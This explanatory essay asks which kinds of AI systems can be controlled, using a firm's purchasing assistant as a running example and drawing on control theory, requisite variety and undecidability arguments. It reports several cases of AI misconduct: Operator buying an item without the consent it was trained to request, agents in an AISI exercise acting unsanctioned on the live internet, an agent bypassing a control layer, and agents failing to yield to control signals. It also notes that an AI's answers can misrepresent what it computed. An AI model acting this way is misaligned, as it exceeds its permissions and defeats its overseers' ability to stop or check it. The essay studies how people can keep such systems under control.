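# Which kinds of AI systems can be controlled, and why it depends on the type

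## What does it mean to control an AI system?

Controlling an AI system means being able to stop, restrict or redirect it in time to prevent an unwanted outcome. One view is that how well people can do this depends in large part on how developers build the system around the model and what they connect it to, so the same model may be controllable in one system but not in another.

The claim depends on the difference between a model and a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a program that processes inputs and generates outputs. A system is one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, into something people can use.

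A firm might give its purchasing department an assistant built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write text in reply. In the first month, the staff type questions and read the answers. A year later the same model, unchanged, can pay invoices from the firm's bank account. A mistake that once took a clerk a few minutes to check may now send money to a stranger.

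Two groups of researchers give the claim some support. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers now deploy models with tools, memory and long tasks, so the results of safety tests may depend substantially on the configuration. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) go further and advise policymakers to work on three things outside the model: the setting in which an organisation uses it, the means it has there to affect the world, and its permissions to use those means.

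Neither source settles the question. The first is about measurement, and a test result that changes with the configuration is only indirect evidence about control. Stix and colleagues chose external factors largely because researchers do not yet agree on which abilities and tendencies inside a model could lead to a loss of control, or at what level. That is a good reason to start with permissions, but it does not show that the inside of the model matters less.

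### Control, oversight, containment and alignment

Writers on AI use "control" in several ways. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as the ability to exercise oversight over a system and to adjust or halt unwanted behaviour. Bengio and colleagues define it as monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, and note that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent to theirs. Treating oversight and intervention as one idea does no harm for many purposes, but it causes problems when comparing systems, because a firm can monitor a system closely without having any means of stopping it.

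It helps to distinguish four terms. *Control* has the narrow sense given at the start, and the words "in time" are an important part of that definition. *Oversight* means that people or institutions watch and judge what a system does, with the authority to have it corrected. *Containment* means limiting what a system can reach, whatever it tries to do. *Alignment* is how well a system's aims match what its developers or users intend.

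The distinction between control and oversight comes mainly from *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), which reviewed how management research, control theory and AI policy use the two terms and found them badly conflated. The paper sorts methods by when they act and at what level. Control acts before or during operation, through engineering or day-to-day management, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either acts after operation or belongs to governance, and it mostly works by finding failures, repairing them or giving people reasons to avoid the next one.

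In the purchasing department, a rule in the payment software that blocks any transfer above €5,000 is control, while an auditor's quarterly review of the payment log is oversight. If the auditor discovers in April that the assistant paid a fake supplier in February, the firm can try to recover the money and can tighten its rules, but it can no longer prevent that payment. Oversight alone can be enough when mistakes are easy to undo. Manheim and Homewood give the example of banks, which miss some fraud as it happens and reverse the transaction later.

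Where they are not, Manheim and Homewood argue, oversight meant to prevent harm needs control behind it. An alarm that flags an odd payment protects nobody unless someone can then hold the payment. Control requires someone either to define in advance what the system may and may not do, or to be present to judge its actions as they happen. Engineers routinely do the first for simple machinery such as fuel injectors, where they can describe the whole device and every condition it will meet. It is much harder to give such a complete description of a purchasing assistant that reads free text from hundreds of suppliers.

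The boundary between control and oversight is not perfectly clear. Manheim and Homewood describe a production line with a human quality inspector at the end. A manager can treat the inspector as separate from the line and overseeing it, or treat the two as one larger system with a control built into it. Manheim and Homewood accept that the choice is partly the manager's, but they insist that the organisation state which description it is using and show that the arrangement catches the failures it is supposed to catch.

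Alignment is also different from control, as an incident that Stix and colleagues describe shows. OpenAI had trained its agent Operator to ask for consent before irreversible steps such as buying goods. A user told it only to find the cheapest option, but Operator bought the item without asking. The training was an attempt at alignment that failed on that occasion, and nothing outside the model stopped the purchase. Stix and colleagues call such a case a "deviation", too minor and too easy to contain to count as loss of control. Their high bar is sensible, since they want governments to plan for national emergencies. In the narrow sense used here, though, the purchase was still a small failure of control, because nobody was able to stop it in time.

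### The control loop

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and a lottery winner doesn't control the lottery, because luck is not reliable. The paper's running example is a thermostat, which is the easiest place to see what control takes in practice.

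Chin and colleagues then separate whoever sets the goal from whatever that person or group uses to reach it. An office manager wants the building to stay within two degrees of 20°C. The thermostat and the heating are the means. To reach the goal they have to run a loop of three steps:

1. Sensing: the thermostat measures the temperature of the room.
2. Decision-making: it compares the reading with the goal and selects a response.
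3. Intervention: the heating or cooling changes the room.

Then the loop starts again, and the next reading includes the effect of the last intervention. The decision step needs a reasonably good model of the surroundings to predict what an intervention will do. The intervention must also be strong enough. A weak heater can't keep a house warm in a blizzard, however good the thermostat is. This requirement is called requisite variety.

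The firm needs the same loop around its assistant. It monitors payments through logs and alerts. A manager decides whether a payment looks wrong, or the firm applies a written rule. The firm might then hold the payment or withdraw the assistant's access to the bank.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies a hazard-analysis method from safety engineering to AI, contains a catalogue of ways in which such loops break. Several translate directly to the purchasing department:

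- The feedback is out of date. The log refreshes overnight, while payments leave every few minutes.
- The stop needs the system's cooperation. The "stop" button sends the assistant a message, and the assistant gets to the message when it has finished its current batch.
- The stop comes too late. Other automated systems, here the bank's, have already picked up the bad instruction and acted on it.
- The stop lands in the middle of something. The assistant has cancelled the order with the old supplier and has not yet placed one with the new supplier, so the firm is left with neither.

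Stopping an AI assistant is not always safe, so a firm that can also steer it to a sensible stopping point has more control than one that can only stop it.

Chin and colleagues define control broadly, by whether people get what they set out to get and not only by whether they can stop a machine. They say explicitly that people might keep control of the things they care about without direct control over AI. This definition is useful because it explains how the firm could lose control of its purchasing even if the assistant never misbehaved, for instance because the staff had forgotten how to check a price. But it is too broad for comparing kinds of system. A firm with a dependable assistant that nobody could stop might count as being in control until the assistant went wrong. Their loop is therefore worth adopting, but with the narrower definition of control.

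Their point that control always belongs to somebody, at some level, also applies here. The finance director who can cut off the bank access has control that the clerk at the next desk lacks. The question of whether a system is controllable is therefore incomplete until it specifies who is supposed to control it.

### Why containing a system is not yet controlling it

If monitoring an agent is not enough, another option is to restrict what it can do. Brooker (2026), writing on a personal engineering blog, argues that agents affect the world only through tools, so the right way to control them is to put them in a box. The box is a strict and predictable layer outside the agent that limits which tools it can call and what it can do with them. Brooker argues that careful prompting and training improve an agent's success rate but cannot make it safe, because people build agents precisely for their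 flexibility.

Containment has a strong advantage, because a limit outside the model holds even when the model is confused. Manheim and Homewood also count sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and fixed rules among the technical means of control. But containment covers only the restricting part of the definition and leaves open what the system does within those limits. If the purchasing assistant may pay any approved supplier, containment will stop a transfer to an unknown account but won't stop the assistant from paying an approved supplier twice.

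A recent incident shows how wide that gap can be. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what advanced models can do, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agents used internet access that AISI had granted on purpose, partly so that they could download the tools they needed, and none broke out of its sandbox.

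The behaviour began on 25 July 2026, but general security monitoring did not raise an alert until the morning of 28 July. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. The intervention part of the loop therefore worked well, but the sensing was about three days late. AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters for the exercise, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. But it shows that a sandbox can contain an agent even when the people running it have lost track of what the agent is doing. Verma (2026) draws a similar lesson from the summer's incidents in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, arguing that AI companies moved quickly to lock things down, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

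Brooker could fairly reply that AISI drew the box badly by allowing open internet access, and AISI is now building finer network controls into these exercises. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can set limits that exclude harmful actions but still let the agent do its job. This seems easy for a payment cap but very hard for a rule like "do not deceive anyone while you solve this problem", since no network filter recognises deception reliably.

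### A test for a running system

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, offer a way to turn all this into a check on a particular product. They call a system controllable if people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it by explicit signals while it runs. Applied to the purchasing assistant on an ordinary Tuesday, with a batch of invoices half done, the test looks like this:

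- Interrupt: a manager orders a halt, and no further payment leaves by any route.
- Override: the finance director's instruction beats the one the assistant was already following.
- Redirect: the manager moves an order to another supplier, and the assistant carries on from there without drifting back to the old plan.
- Constrain: the manager sets a new spending limit mid-run, and the limit still holds at the end of the day.

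Li and colleagues also require the system to remain as useful as usual when nobody is sending such signals, because otherwise an assistant that does nothing would count as the most controllable.

Li and colleagues distinguish controllability from alignment. Alignment shapes what a system does by default, while controllability is about whether people keep their authority when the default turns out to be wrong or in dispute. This is their answer to the objection that a well-aligned system would yield to people anyway, so that better training would remove failures of control. The answer seems right, if incomplete, because even a perfectly loyal assistant may be working from last week's price list, and somebody has to be able to stop it. Their experiments with a benchmark called ControlBench suggest that current agents often fail to yield.

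The test has two gaps, however. One is that Li and colleagues speak of a system *yielding* to authority, which could describe an assistant that stops because it has learned to obey. Such a stop depends on the model, unlike withdrawing the bank password. They do ask for control that is binding in operation and not merely encouraged in training. Requiring each of the four checks to succeed even if the assistant ignores the message would make that demand explicit.

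The other gap is that the test covers the sensing step of the loop less fully than the intervention step. AISI's staff could interrupt their agents, but for three days they did not know that they needed to. Li and colleagues want systems to log the relevant events for later inspection, and their proposed design includes monitoring during the run. Even so, a system could pass all four checks in a demonstration and still escape its owners' control in use if they don't learn promptly that they need to stop it.

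### Five types of system

These demands are harder to meet for some kinds of system than for others. Most of the systems people now build fall into five types. The right-hand column shows the purchasing assistant as the firm extends it.

| Type | What marks it out | The purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tool system | Returns an answer and leaves every action to a person | Answers staff questions about prices and contracts |
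| Retrieval-based system | Looks up outside documents and uses them to form its answer | Searches supplier files before answering |
| Agent | Chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal | Pays invoices, and later runs for a month with its own notes |
| Learned planner | Has learned in training to choose actions for their later effects, with the planning done inside the network | Has been through training that rewards lower yearly costs |
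| Multi-agent system | Consists of several agents that share an environment or exchange messages | Works with other assistants, some of them belonging to suppliers |

Real products mix these types freely, and a single product can combine retrieval, agency and learned planning. The rows of the table describe different aspects of a system rather than successive levels. Retrieval concerns what goes into the model, agency concerns what comes out of it, and learned planning concerns training and may be invisible from outside. The definition of an agent in Bengio and colleagues' glossary spans several rows, since it covers making plans, carrying out tasks of many steps, acting on the surroundings and delegating work to other agents.

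A system's label is therefore a poor guide to how well it can be controlled. A product sold as a chatbot may search a supplier's files and trigger a payment within one conversation, and the firm may have good control over the answers but almost none over the payment. It is more useful to ask which of the features a deployment has and how each one affects the loop.

That is why the purchasing assistant changes in steps. When it only answers questions, a clerk handles every payment. Once it searches supplier files, people outside the firm can write text that reaches the model. When it starts paying invoices, some payments no longer go through the clerk. If it then runs for a month on its own notes, an error in the first week can affect a decision in the fourth. Training it to cut yearly costs changes the model itself, which none of the earlier steps did. Other assistants are then added, some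 of which work for a different company with its own finance director.

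## Which properties of a system make it harder to control?

Whether the firm can control its purchasing assistant depends mostly on what the assistant can do, how much it carries over from earlier work, and how long it runs before anyone checks on it. Control also depends on whether people can undo the assistant's actions and how quickly those actions follow one another.

### Action space

A system's action space is the set of things it can do outside itself, including through its tools. An assistant that only answers questions can do little more than show text to a clerk. With a bank connection it can pay suppliers, and with write access to the supplier list it can change their account numbers. Either permission alone is fairly safe, because changing an account number moves no money, and payments to listed suppliers go only to accounts that somebody has vetted. With both permissions, the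 assistant can send money to any account by first putting that account's number on the supplier list.

The number of tools is a poor measure of an agent's action space. Safin and Balta (2026) observe in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that a new tool or data source adds to what an agent can do only if it widens the range of outcomes the agent can reach in its task. For example, a second search engine adds little to what an agent can do if it already has one.

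The number of possible combinations of actions also makes testing hard. If the assistant has 10 possible actions and takes 20 steps, it can produce 10^20 different sequences. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. Most sequences differ in ways that don't matter, so testers don't need to check every one, but they can only check a tiny sample and can easily miss a rare bad combination.

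Removing an action avoids this problem. If the firm withdraws one of the ten actions, 9^20 sequences remain, about 12% of the original number. This eliminates the 88% of sequences that use that action, and nobody has to work out beforehand which of them are dangerous.

### Statefulness

Statefulness is the degree to which a system's behaviour depends on what it has stored from earlier steps or sessions. An assistant with no memory treats two identical invoices alike, apart from chance variation, but one that keeps notes may pay the first and refuse the second because of something it wrote down. The firm may want this, but it makes a test on a fresh copy a weak guide to how a copy that has been running for six weeks will behave. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, model memory as extra internal state in a control loop and warn that it may cause the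 system to drift if nothing bounds it.

Controls on an agent must also keep a record of what it has already done. Suppose a manager approves one payment of €4,000 and the payment software records this as a flag reading "approved". The assistant can then send the same payment five times, because the flag still reads "approved" each time. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) describes a layer of software between an agent and its tools in which each payment uses up one approval. The number of payments then cannot exceed the number of approvals, whatever the model writes. Gu and Zhu point out that instructions in a prompt, content filters, ordinary access rights and sandboxes do not keep such a record.

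### Autonomy horizon

The autonomy horizon is how long, or for how many steps, a system acts before a person checks it. Suppose each action carries a 0.1% chance of a harmful slip, and slips are independent of one another. The chance of at least one slip in *n* actions is then:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a system has a 0.1% chance of error on each action, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 1% over 10 actions, 10% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. An error rate that looks excellent in a demonstration can therefore make an error more likely than not over a month of heavy use.

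If a clerk checks the log after every tenth payment instead of only at the end, a run of 1,000 payments still has a 63% chance of containing a slip. But if the clerk spots the slip, it will have gone unnoticed for at most 10 payments rather than as many as 1,000. A short horizon therefore helps most when people can still undo the mistake.

The assumption of independence often fails. Suppose that in 0.1% of runs the assistant loads a corrupted price list and gets every payment wrong, while in all other runs it makes no mistakes. The average slip rate is still 0.1% per action, or one slip per run of 1,000 actions. But 999 runs in 1,000 are clean, and the other contains 1,000 wrong payments. The 63% figure greatly overstates how often something goes wrong here, and it doesn't measure how severe the failure is. Memory can also make errors cluster, since the assistant may read the same error in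 its notes many times.

Attackers also break the assumption that errors are independent. A fraudulent supplier can keep rewording an invoice until one version works, so the error rate in ordinary use doesn't predict how often that supplier will succeed. The assumption is most reasonable for small, unrelated errors, such as misreading a digit on a scanned page.

### Reversibility and speed

Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, determined by how the tool works and what a rollback requires in practice, not by who authorised it. A manager's signature does not make a bank transfer any easier to recall. A purchasing clerk can delete a draft order in a second and can probably recover a double payment from an honest supplier with a phone call, but money sent to a fraudster may never come back.

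A system is harder to control when it acts faster than the firm can sense a problem, decide what to do and intervene. If staff need two hours to notice and stop a bad payment, they have time to stop one that settles overnight, but not one that settles in ten seconds. Chin and colleagues describe this problem as a lack of temporal variety. For example, a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year can't keep a room comfortable, however powerful the heater.

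*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the same worry about emergency kill-switches and rollbacks, which may not work for agents that act at superhuman speed or take irreversible steps. The firm could hurry its staff, or it could slow down the payments.

### The five types as bundles of properties

The types of system differ mainly in how they combine these properties.

| Type | Action space | Statefulness | Autonomy horizon |
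|---|---|---|---|
| Tool system | Text on a screen | Usually one conversation | One answer |
| Retrieval-based system | Text, plus queries to outside sources | As for a tool system, unless it can write to the files it later searches | One answer |
| Agent | Payments, edits, messages | From a single task to months of notes | From a few steps to weeks |
| Learned planner | Whatever its tools allow | Whatever its memory allows | Set by the firm, but the system may choose actions for effects that come after the next check |
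| Multi-agent system | All the agents' tools, including combinations across agents | Spread over several memories and the messages between them | Often different for each agent |

Learned planning fits this scheme least well, because two assistants may have the same tools, memory and schedule of checks even though only one has learned to plan.

### What a supervisor can and cannot block

Engineers had a precise version of the control question long before language models. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) laid out what became supervisory control theory, which has since been applied to problems such as manufacturing and traffic. The theory describes a system by the sequences of events it can produce. A supervisor watches these events and can disable only some of them. In a factory, for example, it can stop a machine from taking a new part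 but not from breaking down.

Call the set of all possible sequences *L*, and the set of sequences people want *K*. The 1989 survey by Ramadge and Wonham, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, defines *K* as controllable when:

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

Here K̄ means the sequences in *K* together with all their beginnings, and Σᵤ is the set of events the supervisor cannot disable. The condition requires that if one of these events can happen after the beginning of an acceptable sequence, the result is still the beginning of an acceptable sequence.

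Ramadge and Wonham proved that if *K* is non-empty and contains every beginning of each of its sequences, a supervisor can hold a system to exactly *K* if and only if this condition is met. When the condition fails, there is still a single largest part of *K* that satisfies it. That part, which may be empty, is the most freedom a supervisor can safely allow.

The events for the purchasing assistant are "invoice arrives", "manager approves", "pay" and "payment settles". The firm's payment software can disable "pay" but not "payment settles", because that happens at the bank. The firm wants a rule that no unapproved payment ever settles.

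As written, the rule is not controllable. The sequence "invoice arrives, pay" does not break it, because nothing has settled yet, but settlement can come next and break the rule, and the software can't block it. The largest controllable part of *K* is the set of sequences in which approval comes before "pay". This excludes some harmless sequences, in which the manager approves the payment in the hour between "pay" and settlement, because the supervisor cannot ensure that approval comes before settlement.

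Suppose the firm adds a rule that no payment may settle after the bank has issued a fraud alert about the supplier. Prior approval doesn't help, because the alert can arrive after "pay" and before settlement, and the firm controls neither the alert nor the settlement. The firm can be certain of satisfying the rule only if it never pays anyone.

Gu and Zhu ran into this problem in a model of an agent that releases software. No release may go live during a freeze, an incident can start a freeze at any moment, and once the agent starts a rollout, the infrastructure completes it automatically. They calculated that no safe supervisor could permit any deployment at all. Splitting the rollout in two, with a final "publish" step that the supervisor could refuse, solved the problem. The supervisor could then allow 30 of the model's 32 states, all but the two in which a release had gone live during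 a freeze. For the firm, the equivalent is to have the bank hold each transfer until the payment software releases it, and settle it at the moment of release.

*Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) lets the supervisor force certain events that pre-empt the ones it cannot disable. For example, a cancellation order could pre-empt settlement if it always reached the bank first. It could not if cancelling takes five minutes and settling takes ten seconds, so speed matters here too.

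Gu and Zhu also ran the original one-step rollout with the completion labelled as something the supervisor could refuse. With only that label changed, the calculation now produced a safe supervisor that deployed releases. A firm that wrongly lists "payment settles" among the events it can block could therefore obtain a valid proof of safety for an unsafe system.

### A second route, and events nobody sees

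Suppose the assistant also has a web browser that is logged in to the bank's site. The payment software can disable payments through the official connection, but it can't disable "pay by browser". That event can happen first and take the system out of *K*, so the largest controllable part of *K* is empty. Refining the approval rule won't help, because the rule applies only to the official connection.

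Gu and Zhu's guarantee therefore holds for a running system only if every consequential action passes through their layer. In their example, an agent bypasses the layer by calling the deployment service directly from a command line. The remedy is to seal off the environment and leave the passwords with a trusted broker, so the agent has nothing to log in with. "Pay by browser" is then no longer in *L*, and the firm no longer needs to block it.

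Hidden events cause a different problem, because the same recorded history can call for different actions. For example, a clerk might sometimes pay an urgent invoice by phone without recording it in the payment software. Whether or not the clerk has paid, the software's records show only that an invoice arrived and a manager approved it. The software should pay the invoice if the clerk hasn't, but if the clerk has, paying it would give the supplier the money twice.

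No supervisor can respond differently to two histories that look identical to it. Ramadge and Wonham call *K* observable if, whenever two histories look the same, the same next events are acceptable after both. When some events are hidden, a supervisor for *K* exists only if *K* is both controllable and observable. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) explain in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that with hidden events there may also be no single best supervisor, and the calculation is often intractable.

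A sandbox cannot solve this, because it restricts the agent but cannot make outside systems report what has happened. Gu and Zhu suggest that the supervising layer check the current state before it acts, for instance by checking for a freeze just before it allows a release. The firm's software could likewise check with the bank whether anyone has already paid the invoice.

How much of this applies to AI agents depends on whether anybody can write down *K*, the desired behaviour. Ramadge and Wonham took *K* as given and said they had not addressed how to specify it. Specifying it is easy for a buffer that holds three parts and manageable for approvals, spending limits and the order of steps, but nobody knows how to do it for "buy sensibly". Gu and Zhu's layer has the same limit. It controls which actions happen, in what order and how often, but other checks are needed to detect whether an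 attacker chose the recipient of a permitted payment.

A larger model also makes a system harder to control. Wonham and colleagues note that ten machines with five states each already have about ten million combined states. A purchasing department has more components than this ten-machine system.

### Requisite variety

Where the firm cannot list every event, a cruder law still applies. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby argued in the 1950s that a regulator can deal with only as many kinds of disturbance as it has responses for. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) writes the law of requisite variety as an inequality:

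V(E′) ≥ V(E) − V(R)

*V* is variety, the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states. *E* is the thing to be regulated, *R* is the regulator, and *E′* is the outcome after regulation.

Suppose the assistant can cause 64 distinguishable kinds of trouble, and the staff have four responses: let the payment through, hold it, reduce it or call the supplier. The variety of the trouble, V(E), is 6 bits and the variety of the responses, V(R), is 2 bits. That leaves at least 4 bits of variety, or 16 different outcomes, when the firm wanted only one.

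The inequality depends on different problems having different outcomes under the same response. Switching the assistant off is an exception, because all 64 cases then end with an idle assistant. A crude off switch can therefore work on a very complicated system, as long as the firm can accept an idle assistant. Otherwise the firm has to give its staff more responses, or reduce V(E) by taking away some of the assistant's tools.

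A controller with many possible responses still needs enough information to choose among them. Ashby also held that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) applies this to language models that judge another model's output, and calculates that a score from 1 to 5 carries at most 2.32 bits. In its experiments, a feedback loop did harm when the judge saw none of the constraints in the original instruction (an effect of −0.120). The loop helped when the judge saw 63% of them (+0.042), and helped only slightly more when the judge saw them all (+0.048). By the same arithmetic, a finance director who gets one red, amber or green light a week receives at most 1.6 bits from it, however many actions the director can take.

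Unused powers do not count either. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system could do, from effective variety, what it will do in practice. A manager who is allowed to hold any payment but approves them all out of habit in effect has only one response.

For AI agents, Ashby's law is more useful as a warning than as a calculation, because nobody has a reliable way to count the distinguishable states of a language model with tools. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a one-off audit is the wrong kind of safeguard for a fleet of agents that keeps producing new behaviour, but describes this as a qualitative application of the law, not a proof.

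### Is control impossible in principle?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, make a far stronger claim: for a sufficiently capable system, total containment is impossible even in theory. They start from Alan Turing's result of 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Their argument has four steps:

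1. Suppose a perfect checker exists. Given any program and input, it correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* with any input. Write a new program that first runs *T*, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when *T* stops, since otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
4. The checker's answer about the new program would therefore settle whether *T* stops. No program can settle that for every *T*, so there is no perfect checker.

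To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program could simulate any other program and would take the state of the world as its input.

The proof is sound, but its scope is disputed. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published a reply within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers care about particular ones. For example, a program that prints one line and then ends is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no general procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Developers could also design an AI system so that it never runs arbitrary subroutines.

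Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, but they think a system able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted.

CSER is right about the logic, but its suggestion about subroutines is harder to follow today because many agents routinely write and run their own code. A better reply is that the firm does not need to predict the program. When the assistant requests a €900 payment to an account that is not on the approved list, the payment software checks the list and rejects the request, whatever computation produced it.

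*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is decidable for agents with bounded time and memory, provided that a program can always recognise a dangerous request. The only general method is to run the agent and check each request. A program can recognise an unapproved account by checking a list. It can't always recognise a script that will do damage when somebody runs it later, because that requires predicting what an arbitrary program will do. Limiting the agent's own time and memory doesn't solve this, but limiting the scripts' time and memory would.

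How long a system acts autonomously also affects how hard it is to control. According to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), no method can decide in general whether an agent will ever resist correction, but a verifier can efficiently check whether it will do so within a fixed number of steps. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that developers should build guarantees into the architecture, including one that the system always halts after finitely many steps.

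The undecidability argument rules out a universal checker but does not apply to deliberately restricted systems. Even for those, "decidable" means only that some procedure would eventually finish, and a procedure that has to work through 10^20 sequences is of no practical use to the firm.

### Two scales of agency and autonomy

Several researchers have tried to define levels for such properties. Eslami and Yu rank systems by how much they may change about their own decision-making while they run. Safin and Balta use separate axes for agency (what a system can perceive and affect) and autonomy (how far it acts without human involvement). They adapted the autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues.

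| Level | Eslami and Yu: what the system may change as it runs | Safin and Balta, agency: what it can reach | Safin and Balta, autonomy: what the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Only the material people supply | Commands each sub-task |
| 2 | Its memory and parameters | Safe local tools | Works back and forth with the agent |
| 3 | Its choice of tool or strategy | Outside sources, read-only | Confirms the agent's plan |
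| 4 | How its components fit together | Outside records, with cheap undo | Approves consequential actions |
| 5 | Its goals and its own design | Payments and final filings, with costly undo | Monitors and can step in |

The two papers use "agency" to mean different things, and their scales can rank the same systems in opposite orders. A script that pays every matching invoice at midnight by a fixed rule can empty a bank account. It is at level 1 on Eslami and Yu's scale because it changes nothing about itself, but at level 5 on both of Safin and Balta's axes. A research assistant that revises its own goals as it reads market prices can't empty the account if it cannot write to any outside record. Eslami and Yu would put this assistant at level 5, while Safin and Balta would put its agency at level 3.

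For control in the narrow sense, Safin and Balta's scheme is more useful than Eslami and Yu's. Its agency axis tracks the action space and accounts for reversibility, and its autonomy axis is close to the autonomy horizon. Eslami and Yu put all tool calls at level 3, whether the tool is a calculator or a bank transfer. But their scale does capture memory, which has no level of its own in Safin and Balta's scheme, and it highlights systems that rearrange their own workflow, for which last week's test results may no longer hold. Eslami and Yu's mathematics concerns the stability of feedback loops in machines such as vehicles, and applying it to a purchasing department would take a lot of work.

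Safin and Balta also argue that an agent's autonomy and agency should limit each other. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances people get to correct its errors, so its agency has to be limited to what the model can handle reliably alone. An agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts summaries to a dashboard can run with almost no supervision, because it cannot change any official record. A powerful tool that updates records or sends formal notices is acceptable if a person triggers every step. They consider the hardest agent to deploy to be one that carries out a whole procurement process by itself, writing to official records throughout.

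They present this trade-off qualitatively, without a formula, but simple arithmetic supports it. A thousand unchecked actions at a 0.1% slip rate produce one slip on average, which is tolerable when each action is a search and much less so when each is a payment. Once the purchasing assistant pays invoices for a month unsupervised, it is at the top of both axes. The firm may never have decided to put it there, since it granted each new permission as a separate, small decision.

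## Is an AI that only answers questions controllable?

The firm could instead give its purchasing assistant no permissions and leave every payment to a clerk. Writers on AI safety have proposed the same restriction since at least 2012 for far more capable systems, including ones that outthink their users.

### Tools, oracles and bounded services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for tool systems in a 2012 essay, which Gwern Branwen quotes at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. Karnofsky argued that the software has no reason to trick the driver, because it does not aim to make the driver take the route.

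In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would optimize some quantity, such as the length of a journey. A tool then displays the result, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Programmers can choose which version to build wherever they can separate the calculation from the action, and Karnofsky thought they could do so with nearly all existing software.

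This difference matters a lot for control. If the assistant recommends an order that looks wrong, the clerk can stop the order by doing nothing, whether or not the assistant cooperates.

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, also from 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom were less confident. They studied "oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and accepted that it might have aims of its own. After reviewing ways to isolate an oracle and shape its motivation, they concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. They agreed with Karnofsky about the restriction on actions but disagreed about whether the system would be trying to achieve anything.

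Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes limiting the task. It describes AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a defined job with limited resources in a limited time. The firm might use one service to read invoices, another to compare prices and a third to draft orders. Together, such services could do everything a general agent could, without any one of them pursuing a goal for months. The proposal works as long as nobody connects the services into a loop that pursues such a goal.

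In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that developers should not build systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. Developers could still build a highly intelligent system for a narrow task, or a broadly knowledgeable one that leaves decisions to people. Aguirre wants governments to enforce this limit, which is relevant to the objection that agents will push tools out of the market.

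### Answers that people follow

An answer has effects once somebody acts on it. If an AI assistant tells a clerk that a supplier has a new bank account, and the clerk updates the record and pays, the money goes to the same account as if the assistant had made the payment itself. Formally, the assistant can only put text on a screen, but in practice its actions include anything the clerk will do on its advice. Control therefore depends on whether the clerk can recognise a bad answer before acting on it.

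Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, and people can verify a random sample of the rest, as Gwern notes in summarising Bostrom's later work. If the assistant proposes a way to split 40 orders among six suppliers within a budget, the clerk can add up the figures in a minute. But if it predicts that a supplier will be solvent in three years, nobody can check that before signing the contract. Sampling also misses rare errors. If 1% of answers are badly wrong, a check of 50 random answers has only a 39% chance of including one.

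Armstrong also pointed out that the summary in Karnofsky's second step may leave out the drawback people would care about most, or describe a plan as favorably as possible. Any plan has thousands of consequences, and something has to select the few that appear on the screen. Google Maps selects them by rules that its programmers wrote, but a large neural network has no line of code that separates the calculation from the summary.

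So Karnofsky's separation holds only in part. Developers can still ensure that a language model outputs nothing but text, but they can't ensure in the same way that the text accurately reports what the network computed. Gwern adds that a capable tool will contain its own search and planning, which may arrive at harmful means to an end even though no one asked for an agent.

These objections do not show that tool systems are hard to control in general. A firm has very good control when it asks questions whose answers it can check, and then checks them. It has less control when it relies on the system for judgements its staff could not make themselves, which is also where a highly capable system would be most useful.

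### Predictions that change what they predict

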